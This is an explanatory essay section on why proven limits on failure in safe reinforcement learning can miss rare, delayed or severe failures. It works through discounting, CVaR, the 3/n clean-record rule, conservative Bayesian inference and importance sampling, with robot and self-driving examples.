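Even a routine reset may be incomplete. A robot returned to its starting position after a fall can have a cracked joint that the recorded state doesn't show. A designer can check for such damage by running the same fixed policy before and after training. If the resets are complete, the policy's failure rate should be the same both times. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% with 80% probability takes about 1,100 episodes each time, and those episodes cause further wear.

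## Rare, delayed and severe failures, and the limits of testing

Even when every reset is complete, a proven limit on failure can allow serious accidents. Many of the theorems bound the discounted probability of a yes-or-no event, so later failures count for less and a stumble counts as much as a crash.

### Failures that come late

An agent can meet a limit on discounted failure probability either by avoiding failures or by postponing them. With γ = 0.99, a policy that always fails after 350 steps has a discounted failure probability of 2.97%, so it satisfies a 3% limit. A policy that fails at the first step in 4% of episodes, and never otherwise, exceeds that limit even though it fails 25 times less often.

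The table shows how far in the future a failure that is certain to happen must be to meet a 3% limit. The times assume 50 decisions per second, the rate Ju and colleagues used in their experiments with a four-legged robot.

| Discount factor γ | Steps until the failure | Time until the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10 | 0.2 seconds |
| 0.9 | 34 | 0.7 seconds |
| 0.99 | 349 | 7 seconds |
| 0.999 | 3,505 | 70 seconds |

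If episodes last at most T steps, discounting gives every failure a weight of at least γ^T, so the true failure probability is at most the discounted limit divided by γ^T. For 500-step episodes with γ = 0.99, a 3% discounted limit gives a bound of 4.6, which is vacuous because a probability can't exceed 1. A designer could lower the discounted limit to 0.02%, or keep it at 3% and raise γ to 0.9999, which gives a bound of 3.15%. But raising γ this far multiplies the policy-change term in *Conservative Safety Critics* by about 10,000 and the slack in Wagener and colleagues' bound by 100.

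The critic of Ju and colleagues predicts failures within a fixed number of steps instead of discounting later ones. When they pushed the robot harder than in training, a window of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best compromise between safety and reward. A window of 50 steps tended to do worse, which they attribute to longer forecasts being harder to learn and making the agent too cautious. With the 25-step window, the critic can detect a failure 26 steps away only after one more step, which is early enough only if the robot can still regain its balance. Ju and colleagues don't prove a bound.

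### Severe failures

A failure indicator equals 1 both for a stumble that scratches a robot and for a crash that injures someone. A designer can instead assign a cost to each outcome and limit the expected cost, but a low probability can offset a very large cost. Suppose one policy stumbles in 2% of episodes, at a cost of 1 each time, and another never stumbles but causes a disaster with a cost of 1,000 in one out of 50,000 episodes. Both have an expected cost of 0.02 per episode.

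Tail-risk constraints limit the average cost of the worst episodes. A common measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over a chosen percentage of the worst episodes, such as the worst 1% of all episodes.

| Measure | Frequent stumbles | Rare disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability per episode | 2% | 0.002% |
| Expected cost | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of episodes | 0.4 | 0.4 |
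| Average cost of the worst 1% | 1 | 2 |
| Average cost of the worst 0.01% | 1 | 200 |

The failure indicator makes the second policy look a thousand times safer. The average over the worst 5% of episodes doesn't separate the two policies, because that 5% contains every costly episode of both, so the average equals the expected cost divided by 0.05, which is the same for both. To expose a rare disaster, the designer has to average over a fraction of episodes nearly as small as the disaster's probability.

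A narrow tail is hard to estimate. A sample of 1,000 episodes has a 98% chance of containing no disaster, in which case the second policy's estimated tail cost is zero. Observing ten disasters takes about 500,000 episodes on average. The designer also has to assign a cost to each outcome, because averaging the tail of a yes-or-no failure indicator only rescales the failure probability. Srinivasan and colleagues also point out that methods that minimise CVaR don't guarantee that the policies an agent tries while learning are safe.

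Ju and colleagues combine several critics into a pessimistic estimate that is also a CVaR, but it averages the most pessimistic predictions instead of the worst outcomes, so it doesn't measure how bad a failure would be.

A simpler option is to give each kind of failure its own indicator and limit, such as 2% for stumbles and one in a million for disasters. Each failure then has to be recorded by kind. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) give the example of a car's safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions, including two unnecessary interventions and two missed ones. If the log recorded only four errors, without their kind, any number of them from zero to four could have been missed interventions. The 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of misses could then be anywhere from 0.006% to 0.018%.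 They find that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

### A theorem that assumes rare failures away

The theorem of Srinivasan and colleagues doesn't cover one-in-a-million failures, because it assumes that any action that can lead directly to a failure does so with probability above τ, which is 0.1 by default. Taken literally, the assumption applies to each failure state separately, so it also excludes a 20% risk spread evenly over 20 different ways of falling, each with a probability of 1%.

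This probability floor excludes the failures that are hardest to learn about. If an action has more than a 10% chance of causing a failure, 29 tries will reveal at least one failure with 95% probability. At a 0.1% chance, reaching the same probability takes about 3,000 tries.

Suppose a robot has a fast gait that causes a fall with probability 0.1% at each step, and a slow gait that never does. The agent always prefers the fast gait, and the critic is exact for that behaviour. With the default γ of 0.7, the fast gait's score is

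0.7 × 0.001 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.999) ≈ 0.23%

The score is far below the 10% threshold, so the veto allows the fast gait at every step. Over a 500-step episode, the robot has a 39% probability of falling. The critic is exact, the data can cover every state and action, and a safe action is always available, so the floor is the only condition missing. The discounted failure probability is still within its limit, but it does not indicate how often the robot falls.

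No test can confirm the floor, because even a very long run of trials without a failure can't show that a risk is exactly zero.

### How much a clean record can show

If a policy fails in each episode independently with probability p, it completes n episodes without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is 5% when p ≈ ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. After n episodes without a failure, a designer can therefore claim with 95% confidence only that the failure probability is below about 3/n.

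Showing that at most one episode in a million fails takes about three million episodes without a failure. At ten seconds each, that is almost a year of continuous operation. If one failure occurs, the number of episodes required rises to about 4.7 million.

The calculation applies only to a fixed policy. Suppose a learner completes three million episodes without a failure and updates its policy every 500 episodes. This bounds only the average failure rate of its 6,000 policies. One of them could fail in 0.5% of episodes, 5,000 times the claimed limit, and still have an 8% chance of completing its 500 episodes without a failure.

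### Adding prior evidence to a clean record

Reliability engineers often have evidence about a system besides test results, such as its design or the record of similar systems. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with test results, but it normally requires a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing. When failures are rare or absent, the conclusion depends heavily on the choice of prior.

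Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires an assessor to state only part of a prior belief. For example, the assessor may be 90% confident that a self-driving car's failure rate meets an engineering goal g, which is well below the limit p the assessor wants to claim. Many prior distributions fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim.

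For a record without failures, the worst prior places all of the assessor's confidence b exactly at the goal g and the rest just above p. A system that misses the goal is then only barely worse than claimed, which makes it as hard as possible to expose by testing. After n clean miles or episodes, the confidence that the failure rate is at most p is at least

b·(1 − g)ⁿ / [b·(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − b)·(1 − p)ⁿ]

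Zhao and colleagues apply this to the US rate of road deaths with human drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles. Under the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe takes 275 million miles without a death. The requirement drops to 69 million miles if the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and rises to 476 million if the assessor starts out only 10% confident of this.

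In the same proportions, supporting a one-in-a-million claim about a robot takes about 755,000 clean episodes with 90% prior confidence, 3 million with 50% and 5.2 million with 10%. The method therefore reduces testing only if the designer already has good reason to think the robot is much safer than the claim requires. No number of clean episodes can support a claim stricter than the goal g.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that prior confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that stops the car. A neural safety critic provides less basis for such confidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) similarly distinguishes protection software, which may be free of faults, from driving software, which relies on imperfect machine learning and so can't be expected to be free of faults.

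The method also assumes that each mile carries the same risk, independently of the others. This requires a fixed system in unchanging conditions, as the 3/n rule does.

### Carrying evidence over to a new policy

An extension of the method lets an assessor apply evidence from an old version of a system to a new one, based on the assessor's stated confidence that the new version is no worse. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. At 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million new miles, and at 80%, about 170 million.

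The last figure is larger than the 69 million miles the old version needed. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor strongly believed the old version met the engineering goal, but has only a weaker, indirect belief that the new one does.

This kind of evidence quickly loses its value when a policy is updated often. Suppose each update independently has a 99% chance of leaving the policy no worse. After 230 updates, the chance that none of them made it worse is below 10%. Suppose also that this is the assessor's only basis for comparing the latest policy with the first, and that the prior confidence in the first was 90%. The first policy's clean record then supports no confidence in the latest one, because Zhao and colleagues' theorem requires the two confidence levels to add up to more than 100%.

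The argument is stronger when the change can only remove failures. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, give the example of adding an independent safety monitor to an existing system, so that the new system fails only in situations where the old one also failed. They still allow some doubt, because an added safety device can occasionally make a system less safe. A reinforcement learning update isn't limited to removing failures, since it can change the agent's actions in any state.

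Evidence also loses value when only the conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer, assuming 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. In this example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. The paper holds the car's software fixed and leaves updates to future work.

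### Making rare failures happen more often

A designer with a simulator can make dangerous conditions more frequent than they are in reality and correct for this afterwards. This method, importance sampling, weights each simulated run by its real probability divided by its probability in the simulation. The estimated failure probability is the average of these weights over all runs, counting runs without a failure as zero.

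For example, suppose a strong gust hits the walkway on one walk in 10,000 and makes the agent fall half the time, so it falls on 0.005% of its walks. If the simulator produces a gust on half the walks, each walk with a gust has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The agent falls on about 250 of 1,000 simulated walks, which gives an estimate of 0.25 × 0.0002, or 0.005%. The standard error is about 5% of the estimate. Matching this precision by counting falls under normal conditions would take over six million walks.

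In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) applied this method to a simulated four-legged robot, using a learned risk score to select difficult terrain. From 119,990 simulated runs, they estimated that the original policy failed with probability 0.0358%. Those runs produced at least 681 failures, compared with the roughly 43 expected from ordinary sampling. They counted getting stuck and running out of time as failures, as well as falling, so even a precise estimate doesn't show how often the robot falls.

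The estimate is correct on average only if the designer finalizes the policy before testing it, knows the real probability of each scenario, and gives every possible scenario some chance of appearing. Even then, uneven weights can make it imprecise. In 50 trials with a real robot arm, the weights were so uneven that the effective sample size was only 12.4. The estimated failure rate of the improved system was 3.7%, with a 95% interval from 1.3% to 6.6%.

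Their results also show why a system's clean record may not hold after an update. In simulated runs matched by random seed, the updated walking system succeeded in 681 cases where the original had failed, but failed in 335 where the original had succeeded.

An estimate that is correct on average can still be too low in any one test. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper limit on the failure rate that holds with a chosen confidence for a finite number of runs. The proof requires the weights to have a known maximum, which is ensured by drawing a fixed share of runs from the normal conditions. It also assumes that the probabilities are known and that a test correctly identifies every failure. For a simulated quadrotor with a true failure rate of about 1.37%, a million runs gave an upper limit of 1.38%,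 compared with 1.43% from counting failures.

This limit is less useful for very rare failures. It includes a term of 7·ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)) times the largest possible weight, where N is the number of runs and 1 − β is the confidence. At 95% confidence and with the largest weight from the quadrotor test, this term alone stays above one in a million until N reaches about 10 million. If a fixed policy completed three million ordinary runs without a failure, that would be enough to show, at the same confidence, that its failure rate is below one in a million.

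Long episodes make importance sampling harder, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. If each of 100 steps is 10% less likely in the simulation than in reality, the run's weight is almost 38,000. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer write in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) that existing importance sampling methods don't scale to long sequences of decisions in large state spaces. They choose the simulated disturbances according to the current state, which gave more accurate estimates on four test systems.

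The main alternative, importance splitting, copies runs that have come part of the way to a failure and continues each copy separately. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) notes that the method's efficiency depends strongly on where the designer splits the runs. Failures that happen without warning offer no natural points for splitting, unlike those that develop gradually.

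*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to much rarer events in language models. For a fixed model and input, the method trains a modified copy of the model to produce a chosen event more often, then weights the copy's outputs by their probability under the original model. It was tested on events as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, the average 95th-percentile error was 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16, with 128 samples per estimate. An error of that size is small enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million, but too large to certify a limit within a factor of two.

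All these methods depend on finding the ways a system fails. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a problem with three separate failure regions, where an adaptive sampler can easily overlook one and give a biased estimate. A learner can create the same problem by changing its policy. Suppose the agent on the walkway learns to withstand gusts but now falls on one walk in 20,000 for a reason unrelated to wind. The true risk is still 0.005%, but there is a 95% chance that 1,000 simulated walks with extra gusts will include no falls, which would make the estimated risk zero.
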